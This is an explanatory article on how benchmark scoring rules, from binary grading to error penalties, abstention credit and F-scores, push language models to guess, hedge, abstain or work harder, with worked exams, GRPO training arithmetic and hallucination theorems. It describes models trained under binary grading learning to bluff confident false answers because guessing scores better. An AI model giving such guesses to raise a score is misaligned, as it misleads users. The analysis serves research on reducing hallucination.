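# Guessing, hedging and abstaining: how grading rules shape what language models answer

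## What a model can do when it is unsure, and how a grade reaches it

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models that their developers have trained further to answer questions. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. Many of these rules count only correct answers. The choice of rule matters mostly on questions that a model can't answer reliably. On those, the model may guess, answer vaguely, say "I don't know" or spend longer trying to work out the answer, and different rules rank these replies differently.

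"Unsure" here describes a model's output and implies nothing about feelings. One way to measure it is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and count the model as unsure if its answers vary. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues asked each question 100 times in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more often that answer was right.

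### Four kinds of reply

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses nearly the same definition. Typically, the model sounds confident even though its answer changes from one attempt to the next. In the research paper behind that article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Some researchers use the word for any output that the training data or the prompt does not support, but a made-up birthday is a hallucination on either definition.

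Abstention means declining to answer, typically with "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the subject by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), also counts refusals of harmful requests as abstention, but the abstentions that matter for grading come from missing knowledge.

A hedge falls between a guess and an abstention. It avoids full commitment by being vague, offering several candidate answers or expressing doubt. The term comes from linguistics. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces it to George Lakoff's 1973 work on words that make a statement more or less fuzzy, and to Bruce Fraser's later point that such words let speakers adjust how far they commit to a statement's truth. For a question about a date, the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues contrasts the hedge "Sometime in autumn" with the bluff "September 30".

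Hedged replies are awkward to grade. Wei and colleagues sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst). A reply that names Weghorst but adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk scored too counts as incorrect, because it still contradicts the right answer despite the hedge. A suggestion to look it up online counts as not attempted. Other replies decline and then offer an answer anyway, and a grader that only looks for "I don't know" will misclassify them. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) records abstentions and attempted answers separately. When its researchers steered the model Qwen 3.5 towards abstaining, 88% of its replies contained an abstention, but 60% contained an attempted answer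 as well.

A model can also do more work before it answers. In ten trials run by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Extra work doesn't help with a birthday that was never in the training data, unless the model can search for it. So a wrong answer may mean that the model should have abstained or that it should have done more work, and a score that records only the error doesn't show which.

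### One exam, three takers

A hypothetical exam with 100 questions illustrates how different grading rules score these replies. Every test taker knows the answers to 50 questions and has a hunch on each of the other 50 that is right 20% of the time. The guesser writes down every hunch and can expect 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. The abstainer leaves the hard half blank and gets 50 right and none wrong. The worker works through the hard half, gets 80% of it right, and answers every question, for a total of 90 right and 10 wrong.

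Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or a blank, so the total is the accuracy. An error penalty of L takes L points off for each wrong answer and leaves blanks at zero.

| Taker | Right | Wrong | Blank | Binary grading (L = 0) | L = 1/4 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Abstainer | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
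| Worker | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 87.5 | 80 |

Binary grading puts the guesser ten points ahead of the abstainer, although both know the same things. A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer puts the guesser thirty points behind. At a penalty of 1/4 they tie, because a guess that is right one time in five gains 0.2 points on average and loses 0.2. For any penalty L, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above the threshold t = L/(1+L).

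All three rules reward the worker's effort, though not equally. The fair comparison is with the best score available without any work. Under binary grading, that is the guesser's 60, and the work adds 30 points. Under a penalty of 1, it is the abstainer's 50, and the work again adds 30. The penalty reverses the ranking of the guesser and the abstainer but doesn't change how much the work adds. The work adds the most, 37.5 points, under a penalty of 1/4, because guessing and abstaining score the same there.

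Harsher penalties shrink the worker's lead over the abstainer, who skips the hard half. At L = 4, the worker loses 40 points for ten errors and scores 50, the same as the abstainer. At higher penalties the worker scores less than the abstainer, unless the worker can tell which ten answers are wrong and leave them blank. The worker then scores 90 whatever the penalty.

Coverage and selective accuracy together describe a test-taker more fully than any single total. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. (Wei and colleagues call the latter "correct given attempted", and Wen and colleagues call it "reliable accuracy".) The guesser has 100% coverage and 60% selective accuracy, the abstainer 50% and 100%, and the worker 100% and 90%. Real models can differ just as much. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported that its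 o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but its selective accuracy is about 24%, against 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

Published "hallucination rates" need care because their denominators differ. OpenAI divides errors by all questions, which gives 40% for the guesser and 10% for the worker. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, divides errors by the questions the model did not answer correctly. By that measure the guesser and the worker both score 100%, because neither leaves a question blank. This second rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to find the right one, not how often a user can expect a false statement.

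The worker's ability to pick out the ten bad answers depends partly on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. When a model is well calibrated, three quarters of all the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. The usual comparison, which goes back to the statistician A. P. Dawid, is with weather forecasting, where it should rain on about three quarters of the days given a 75% chance of rain. Calibration is separate from knowledge. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later article in *Nature*, the same four researchers (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) point out that a model could be wrong every time and still have no calibration error, as long as it attached 0% confidence to every answer. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model will hold back its guesses. The guesser could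 write "20%" beside each hunch and be perfectly calibrated, but a rule that counts only right answers would still reward handing in the hunches.

### Three routes from the grade to the model

The simplest way for a benchmark score to shape a model is for developers to use it when choosing architecture, training methods and data. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 465 models on 30 benchmarks, describes the usual procedure, in which developers train small versions, rank them by benchmark score and use the ranking to predict which large version will do best. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, developers compared three candidate mixes of training data by their mean score on 13 benchmarks. Two of the 13, MMLU-Pro and BBH, give no credit for "I don't know", according to the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. Other things equal, a mix that made the model abstain more often would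 score worse on both.

Selection continues after training has begun. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports how GitHub chose among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different moments of one training run. Scores on a quick 19-item test fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints, and each of the two models GitHub shipped had the top score in its run. The test covers code editing, where "I don't know" hardly comes up, so it shows selection by score without showing that guessing was rewarded. But if a habit of guessing raises the score, this kind of selection gives users the copies with that habit, even if the model has no information about the scoring rule.

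Training uses the score more directly. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method in which a model writes replies, a program checks them, often against a reference answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In the older method, the score came from a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences. A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" of the field. For each question, the model writes a group of replies, and the algorithm scores them and subtracts the group's average from each score. Replies above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from it. The original version used 64 replies per question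 and also divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use groups of eight and leave out the division, which simplifies the arithmetic.

Suppose a model gives eight replies to a hard question: two correct answers, four wrong ones and two instances of "I don't know". Under binary grading, the average score is 0.25. The correct answers score 0.75 above the average and the other six replies score 0.25 below it, so training discourages "I don't know" just as strongly as a wrong answer. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, the average for the same eight replies falls to −0.25. The correct answers are then 1.25 above the average, the wrong ones 0.75 below it, and "I don't know" 0.25 above it, so training now encourages abstaining.

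The rules differ even more on a question that the model cannot yet solve. If a group of eight replies contains six wrong answers and two abstentions, binary grading scores them all at zero. *NGRPO* (2025) explains that when every reply in a group has the same score, none is above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the abstentions score 0.75 above the average and the wrong answers 0.25 below. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) warns that the model can then stop attempting hard questions before it is good enough to score better by attempting them than by abstaining. The worker in the invented exam started with an 80% success rate on the hard half, but a model in training may start at 20% and can improve only by attempting such questions.

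If the prompt states a grading rule, the rule can also affect a model's answers without selection or training. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed that benchmarks tell the model in each question to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1−t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With t at 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. Their *Nature* article calls such a question an open rubric. A closed rubric does not state the scoring, so any penalty can affect the model only through selection or training. In their 2026 article, they gave open rubrics with thresholds from 0 to 90% to four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

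Some benchmarks give the model only part of the grading rule. AA-Omniscience takes off one point for each error, and its prompt, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The prompt does not state the size of the penalty, which the model needs to know to decide whether to answer. A model with a 40% chance of being right should abstain if an error loses 1 point but answer if it loses a quarter of a point.

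## When a guess, a blank or real work pays: the arithmetic of scoring rules

Whether to answer or abstain depends on whether an answer scores more on average than a blank. This comparison takes one line of algebra for a fixed penalty, and a few more for binary grading and for the F-score, a summary number that some benchmarks report. It gets harder when the model can also work on the question, because work takes effort and the scoring rule affects how much effort is worthwhile.

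### One threshold, three ways to write it

Suppose that an answer has a chance p of being right. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, the answer earns on average

p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L

The expected score for answering is above zero when p > L/(1 + L), where p is the probability of being right and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The right-hand side is the threshold t, and solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t). Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The penalty has to grow much faster than the threshold, reaching 99 for a threshold of 99%.

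The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives this formula and lists some natural values, including t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2. The formula gives a penalty of 3, as does their later *Nature* article. The slip matters for a model with a 70% chance of being right. With a penalty of 2, the threshold is two thirds, and answering earns the model 0.1 points on average. With a penalty of 3, answering loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain.

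A benchmark can also score errors as zero and give credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns t, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so answering is still the better choice when p > t. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues call this credit "strategically equivalent" to the penalty, and they prefer it because test-takers can read the threshold directly from the rubric. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns the credit version into the penalty version. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) subtract t but don't divide, so the expected score of an answer is p − t. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85.

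| L | t | Penalty version (right, abstain, wrong) | Credit version | Version of Terven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1, 0, −3 | 1, 0.75, 0 | 0.25, 0, −0.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1, 0, −9 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 0, −0.9 |

In the hypothetical exam with 100 questions, the guesser, the abstainer and the worker scored 20, 50 and 80 with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. If the exam instead gives half a point for each blank and no penalty for wrong answers, they score 60, 75 and 90. Every gap between them halves, so their order and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same.

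The three versions are not interchangeable when a benchmark averages over several thresholds. In the penalty version, an error at t = 0.9 loses nine times as many points as an error at t = 0.5, so the high-threshold questions can dominate the average. In the version of Terven and colleagues, it loses less than twice as many. The choice can also affect training. GRPO compares each reply's score with its group's average, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but halving the scores halves each reply's contribution to the model's update. The original algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the effect of halving.

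All of this assumes that the model can estimate p. Terven and colleagues note that their rule "does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success". Overconfidence loses more points when the penalty is higher. A model that believes it has a 95% chance of being right, but actually has a 60% chance, will answer at a penalty of 3, losing an average of 0.6 points per question, and also at a penalty of 9, losing an average of 3.

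### Chow's rule for machines that may decline

The threshold rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject inputs it can't classify reliably. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restated Chow's rule for two classes. The system rejects an observation if the more probable class has a probability below t, which is set according to the relative penalties for errors and rejections.

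The exam penalty is a special case. A blank scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + L less. A blank is better when the chance of an error exceeds the ratio of these two losses, 1/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, a blank is better when the chance of an error is above 25%, which is the 75% threshold again.

With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least one half, so a classifier with a rejection threshold below 50% never abstains. By the same reasoning, a penalty below 1 gives a test-taker no reason to leave a true-or-false question blank. Open questions have no such minimum probability. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so even a small penalty gives it a negative expected score.

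Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on how often a system needs to reject. At a threshold of t, every rejected observation has a chance of error above 1 − t, so a system that had to classify the rejected observations would get more than that share of them wrong. The share of rejections therefore can't exceed the system's error rate when it classifies everything, divided by 1 − t. They prove this for two classes, but the argument works for any number. If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong when it answers everything, it should abstain on at most 20% of questions at a threshold of 50%, and at most 40% at a threshold of 75%, and if it abstains more often, its confidence is too low.

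### Why a blank never wins under binary grading

With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any chance of being right justifies an answer. Kalai and colleagues formalize this in Observation 1. They define a binary grader as one that gives each plausible reply either 1 or 0 and gives every abstention 0. The test-taker knows that the grader is binary but not which replies earn the point, so its beliefs are a probability distribution over possible binary graders. They show that, whatever those beliefs are, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

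Every binary grader gives 1 point to at least one reply that is not an abstention, so the chances of the non-abstaining replies earning the point add up to at least 1. Since the number of plausible replies is finite, at least one of them has a chance above zero. That reply has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero.

The result holds for any test-taker, including a model that can search the web, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing. The gain can be small. A model with no information about a birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date, and a penalty of 1/364 for a wrong answer would cancel the gain. The result does not cover questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer, because a grader that gives the point for abstaining does not meet Kalai and colleagues' definition. They mention that the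 Bias Benchmark for QA contains many of these questions. In one, the test-taker must say who planted a bomb, given only that a Christian and a Muslim ran from the scene.

### The F-score has a moving threshold

Wei and colleagues summarize a model's results on SimpleQA with an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and selective accuracy. With c correct answers and a attempts on N questions, these are c/N and c/a, and their harmonic mean is

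F = 2c/(N + a)

One more guess, with a chance p of being right, adds p to the expected number of correct answers and 1 to the number of attempts. The expected score becomes

(2c + 2p)/(N + a + 1)

The expected score after one more guess is a weighted average of the old score F, with weight N + a, and 2p, with weight 1. It is higher than F exactly when 2p > F, so a guess helps when its chance of being right exceeds F/2. The new score is then still below 2p, so further guesses with the same chance also help.

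Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with pointing out the problem, prove a weaker statement in their appendix: a guess with a more than one-half chance of being correct always raises the F-score. The true threshold is half the F-score, so it can't exceed one half, and for most models it is far lower. GPT-4o's F-score of 38.4% on SimpleQA gives a threshold of about 19%.

The threshold thus depends on how good the model is, so the same guesses can lower a strong model's F-score and raise a weak one's. The abstainer in the hypothetical exam has 50 correct answers from 50 attempts, an F-score of 0.67 and a threshold of one third. Adding 50 guesses that are right 20% of the time lowers the score to 0.6. A weaker test-taker who knows only 10 answers has an F-score of 0.18 and a threshold of 9%. Filling the other 90 blanks with guesses of the same accuracy raises that score to 0.28.

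The F-score can also be about the same for models that a fixed penalty would separate. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets only 19% of all questions right, but is right on 80% of those it attempts, has about the same F-score. If each wrong answer loses one point, the first model scores −40 points per 100 questions and the second about 14.

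Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty to avoid this loophole, though they concede that its size is somewhat arbitrary. At a penalty of 9, a model's total is positive only if more than 90% of its attempts are correct, and none of the models they tested in 2024 met that threshold. For any penalty, the total is positive when selective accuracy exceeds t. A positive total is weak evidence that a model abstains well, since points from easy questions can offset the losses from bad guesses. For example, a model that gives 90 certain answers and 10 coin-flip answers has an expected selective accuracy of 95%. At a penalty of 3, it can expect 80 points, but it would score 90 if it left the ten coin flips blank.

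### Adding the cost of work

So far the model's chance of being right has been fixed, but a model can often raise it by reasoning for longer, searching or checking a calculation. The derivation below is original, not a published result, and its numbers are invented.

A quick guess is right 30% of the time. Work raises the chance to 90% and costs k points, which stand for time, computing power or anything else that makes long answers unattractive. Abstaining costs nothing. On the scale of 1, 0 and −L, the guess earns 0.3 − 0.7L on average and the work earns 0.9 − 0.1L − k. With k = 0.65:

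| L | t | Guess | Abstain | Work | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | Guess |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.15 | Work |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.80 | 0 | −0.05 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.00 | 0 | −0.65 | Abstain |

Work is the best choice for penalties between 1/12 and 2.5. Below that range the guess is better, and above it the blank is.

At a penalty of 3, a model that takes the effort of working into account never starts the work, which the threshold formula alone would not predict. A worked answer is right 90% of the time, well above the threshold of 75%, so a model that has already done the work should answer. But that answer earns only 0.6 points on average, which is less than the effort, which counts as 0.65 points.

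A more general formula explains the pattern. Let S be the stake, the difference between the score for a right answer and the score for a wrong one. An answer's expected score is the score for a wrong answer plus S times its chance of being right. Abstaining scores the same as an answer with chance t, because that is what the threshold means. So before its cost, work gains

S × (0.9 − the larger of t and 0.3)

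over the best alternative, as long as t is below 0.9. Above that, even a worked answer isn't worth giving and the gain is zero.

In the penalty version, S is 1 + L, so a higher penalty raises both the stake and the threshold. While t is below 0.3, the best alternative to working is guessing, and a higher stake increases the gain from working. Once t passes 0.3, the best alternative is a blank, which still scores zero, while the remaining errors in worked answers lose more points. The gain therefore peaks when t equals 0.3, the confidence of the unworked guess. In this example the peak is 0.86 points, at L = 3/7, so no penalty makes the work worthwhile if its cost is higher than that. At penalties of 0 and 3, the gain is 0.6 points, just short of the cost. Likewise, in the hypothetical exam, where 20% of the hunches were right, the worker's effort added most at a penalty of 1/4, which sets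 the threshold at 20%.

The formula also gives the value of work that only partly improves the model's chance of being right. Raising that chance from 30% to 50% gains 0.2 points under binary grading. It gains nothing at a penalty of 3, because the model does best to abstain in both cases. This matters in training, where a model may have to reach 50% before it can reach 90%.

### The scale of the scores matters once work has a cost

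With scores of 1 − t, 0 and −t, a right answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one at every threshold. The gain from work is then 0.6 points for thresholds up to 0.3, and it falls steadily after that, to 0.4 at t = 0.5 and 0.15 at t = 0.75. The gain is now at its maximum from t = 0, which is binary grading, so no penalty rewards the work more than binary grading does. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.65 points, the work is never worthwhile. If it is equivalent to losing 0.5 points, the work is worthwhile up to t = 0.4, and beyond that the model should abstain.

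The rescaling didn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining, because it shrank both scores by the same factor. It matters here because the penalty for the work doesn't shrink with them. Neither scale is correct in general. If a training reward deducts a fixed number of points for length, the designers have to decide how large the other scores should be relative to that deduction, because the threshold doesn't determine this.

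Economists who study how to pay forecasters face the same problem. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the rule that best rewards a forecaster for doing research that takes effort before stating a belief. It requires every score to lie between 0 and 1, because otherwise scaling up the scores could make any amount of effort worthwhile. The best rule is V-shaped, meaning that the forecaster's expected score is lowest at the belief held before the research and rises in a straight line on either side.

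*Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) describes this rule as a choice between two bets. Suppose a forecaster initially believes an event has a chance D below one half. A bet on the event pays 1 if it happens, and a bet against it pays D/(1 − D) if it doesn't. For D = 0.3, the bet against the event pays 3/7, and each bet is worth 0.3 on average. Switching from the bet against the event to the bet on it gains 1 point if the event happens and loses 3/7 if it doesn't. Answering instead of abstaining has the same stakes when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3/7, which is the penalty at which the gain from work peaked.

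The match supports placing the threshold at the confidence of the unworked guess, but the forecaster's research changes a belief about a fixed event. The closest equivalent for a language model is checking whether its first hunch is right, not finding a better answer. Binary grading doesn't reward such a check, because the model would submit the hunch either way. If a check shows for certain whether a hunch with a 30% chance is right, the value of the check in the penalty version rises from 0 at L = 0 to 0.3 points at L = 3/7 and then stays there. With scores of 1 − t, 0 and −t, it peaks at 0.21 points, again at t = 0.3. So a penalty encourages checking on either scale, but it encourages the search for a better answer only if the stake grows with the penalty.

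A benchmark normally applies the same penalty to questions of very different difficulty. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* points out that the best rule for one starting belief may give too little reward at another, even one closer to 50%, where motivating effort is otherwise easier. The same happens with a fixed penalty. If the quick guess is right 60% of the time and work again raises that to 90%, working gains 0.43 points under a penalty of 3/7 and 0.75 under the ideal penalty of 1.5. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.65 points, the work is worthwhile only under the second penalty.

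Li and colleagues show how much of the reward for effort can be lost under the quadratic rule, a common score for stated probabilities that falls with the square of the error. If the best rule for a known starting belief rewards effort with c points, the quadratic rule may give as little as c². When c is 0.01, that is a hundredth of the possible reward. They also prove that no rule chosen without knowing the starting belief can guarantee more than 32c², so any fixed rule may lose much of the reward when c is small.

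### When work reveals whether it has succeeded

High penalties discouraged work in the example because 10% of the worked answers were wrong and the model couldn't tell which. After some kinds of work, the model can tell whether it has the right answer. A search may either find the document that settles the question or find nothing, and a program may either pass or fail a decisive test.

Suppose work has a 90% chance of producing an answer that is certain to be correct, and otherwise produces nothing, so the model abstains. Because work never leads to a wrong answer, it earns 0.9 − k at every penalty, or 0.25 points when k is 0.65. Under binary grading, guessing immediately is still slightly better, at 0.3 points. Submitting the 30% guess after failed work would raise the score for working only to 0.28. At any penalty above 1/14, work is the best choice, including at penalties of 3 and 9,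 where the model abstained when work left it less certain.

The table compares the two kinds of work. Each entry is the gain over the best alternative before subtracting the cost.

| L | t | Unsure after work: scores 1, 0, −L | Unsure after work: scores 1 − t, 0, −t | Sure after work: scores 1, 0, −L | Sure after work: scores 1 − t, 0, −t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
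| 3/7 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

A heavy penalty for wrong answers favours a model that can detect when its work has failed, but only if a right answer still scores 1. If a right answer scores 1 − t, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −t, then at t = 0.9 a right answer earns 0.1 points, which justifies very little work.

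Work can be worthwhile even if the model only partly knows which of its answers are wrong. Suppose that 90% of the worked answers are right overall, but the model is certain of 80% of them and has a 50% chance on each of the rest. At a penalty of 3, it gives the certain answers and withholds the others, for a gain of 0.8 points. This is more than the 0.65 points needed to justify the work, and the gain is the same at every higher penalty. A model that is 90% sure of every answer has the same accuracy when both answer every question, and both are perfectly calibrated. The ability to sort good answers from bad ones keeps work worthwhile under a heavy penalty, and neither accuracy nor calibration measures that ability.

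### Taking away the option to abstain

At a penalty of 3, the unsure worker leaves the question blank because a blank scores zero, while guessing would lose 1.8 points on average and working would lose 0.05. If the exam did not allow blanks, working would be better than guessing whenever the effort counted for less than 2.4 points. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, studies this remedy of removing the safe option for experts who gather information and then decide on someone else's behalf. An expert who may always choose a safe compromise has less reason to find out the facts.

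Szalay illustrates the idea with three states of the world and three actions. The two extreme states each have probability 3/8, and the middle one has probability 1/4. Choosing the matching action loses nothing, missing by one step loses 4, and missing by two steps loses 16. An expert who knows only these probabilities picks the middle action and loses 3 on average, so learning the true state is worth at most 3. Without the middle action, an uninformed expert loses 7 on average. An informed one loses 1, because no action matches the middle state, which occurs a quarter of the time. Learning the state is now worth 6, and the expert will give up as much as that to learn it.

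Banning the compromise also does harm, because the compromise is sometimes correct. In Szalay's example, the expert and the person who relies on the decision each lose 1 on average, even when the expert is fully informed. For the two combined, the ban is worthwhile only if the information costs between 3 and 4. On an exam, the ban forces a guess on every question that no amount of work would solve, at a loss of 1.8 points each in the example above.

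A milder measure is to deduct points for abstaining instead of forbidding it. With scores of 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer, the stake is 4 and the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%. The gain from work rises from 0.6 to 1.1 points, which is more than the 0.65 points' worth of effort it requires. But the lower threshold also leads a model to answer when it has a 65% chance of being right, where it would previously have abstained.

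*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) shows that removing options never makes every kind of information more valuable to a decision-maker regardless of their prior beliefs, except in trivial cases where the options removed, or all those left, were never worth choosing. Szalay's expert works harder because of the particular beliefs in the example, and an expert with other beliefs might not.

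Adding an option can make information more valuable in every case only under a strict condition. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor can either put a cast on an injured hand or do nothing. Allowing surgery as well never makes information less valuable, because surgery takes over from only one of the existing options. Allowing gentle exercises can make it less valuable, because they partly replace both. A doctor who was torn between the cast and doing nothing can now prescribe exercises and ignore any test that would shift the diagnosis only a little.

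Credit for "I don't know" resembles the exercises, since it replaces whichever answer the model is least sure of. When a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely, evidence that makes one of them 60% likely raises the expected score by 0.1 points under binary grading. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, the same evidence adds nothing, because the model abstains with or without it. The reverse is true for a model that is already 80% sure. Evidence that is equally likely to move its confidence to 90% or 70% adds nothing under binary grading, because the model gives the same answer either way. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, the model can abstain when its confidence drops to 70%, so the evidence raises its expected score by 0.025 points.

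## The argument that exam-style grading keeps models guessing

Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and their co-authors explain in two steps where a model's false answers come from and why later training leaves so many of them in place. First, pretraining, the initial stage of training, teaches a model to predict text from a huge collection, and a model that does this well will make up rare facts. Second, later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but developers tune and select models by binary grading, which rewards a guess over a blank. The first step consists of theorems about an idealized model. The second is an argument about how developers work, and it draws most of the objections.

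### What one-off facts predict

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first version of the pretraining step. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a rule. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model that has never read about this lunch can't tell the true sentence from the many false ones with a different food, place or day. A model can learn the rules for sums and inequalities, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors there.

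The proof needs an estimate of how often new text will mention a fact that the training data lacks. Alan Turing devised one, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It is the share of mentions in the training data that are the only mention of their fact, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. The estimate works because, if one mention is removed from the data at random, the monofact rate is the chance that the remaining data lacks its fact.

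Suppose the monofact rate for lunches is 20%. About 20% of the lunches in new text will then be ones the model has never read about, and a model that imitates the text well gives unseen lunches about 20% of its probability in total. It can't tell which of them are real. Since invented lunches vastly outnumber real ones, nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. In general,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − two small terms

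For a guarantee that holds with 99% probability, the two small terms are 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, and 7/√n, where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the second term is 0.7 percentage points.

Kalai and Vempala measure calibration by comparing how often a model produces statements with how often those statements occur in text, not by checking the model's confidence in its answers. A model that has learned almost nothing can be calibrated in this sense, for example by giving every plausible statement the same probability.

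They also show that the minimum can't be much higher in general. A program that memorizes the training facts and produces random unseen statements at the monofact rate is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than that rate.

The theorem assumes error-free training data, at most one fact per document, no prompt, and no unseen statement that is much more likely than the others. Errors in the data would normally cause more hallucinations. But Kalai and Vempala concede that the minimum hallucination rate might be lower if other assumptions don't hold, such as when a document contains several facts.

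The theorem is a poor explanation for made-up references, a notorious kind of hallucination. Most publications appear in several places, such as CVs, indexes and other papers, so their monofact rate should be low and there should be no statistical reason for models to invent them, but models have done so. Kalai and Vempala suggest that one possible reason is limited capacity, since a model has to store much more than titles.

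### Writing a valid answer is harder than recognizing one

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and to training text that contains "I don't know". They did so by comparing the writing of replies with a yes-or-no task, "Is this reply valid?" Half the items in this test are valid replies, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can take the test because it gives every reply a probability. If V is the set of valid replies and E the set of errors, the model counts as classifying a reply as valid when it gives the reply a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The bound, which Kalai and colleagues prove again in *Nature*, is

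err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's replies that are errors, and err_iiv is the share of test items that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). The ratio |V|/|E| is small when a question has far more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to all replies above the cutoff of 1/|E| and those replies' share of the training text.

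To see the size of each term, suppose the text mentions 100 people's birthdays equally often and always gives a date. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 20 people. Each of those dates gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as invalid, including the 20 true ones. Those 20 are 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The ratio |V|/|E| is 1/364, or 0.3%, and δ is zero. The bound guarantees an error rate of at least 19.7%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

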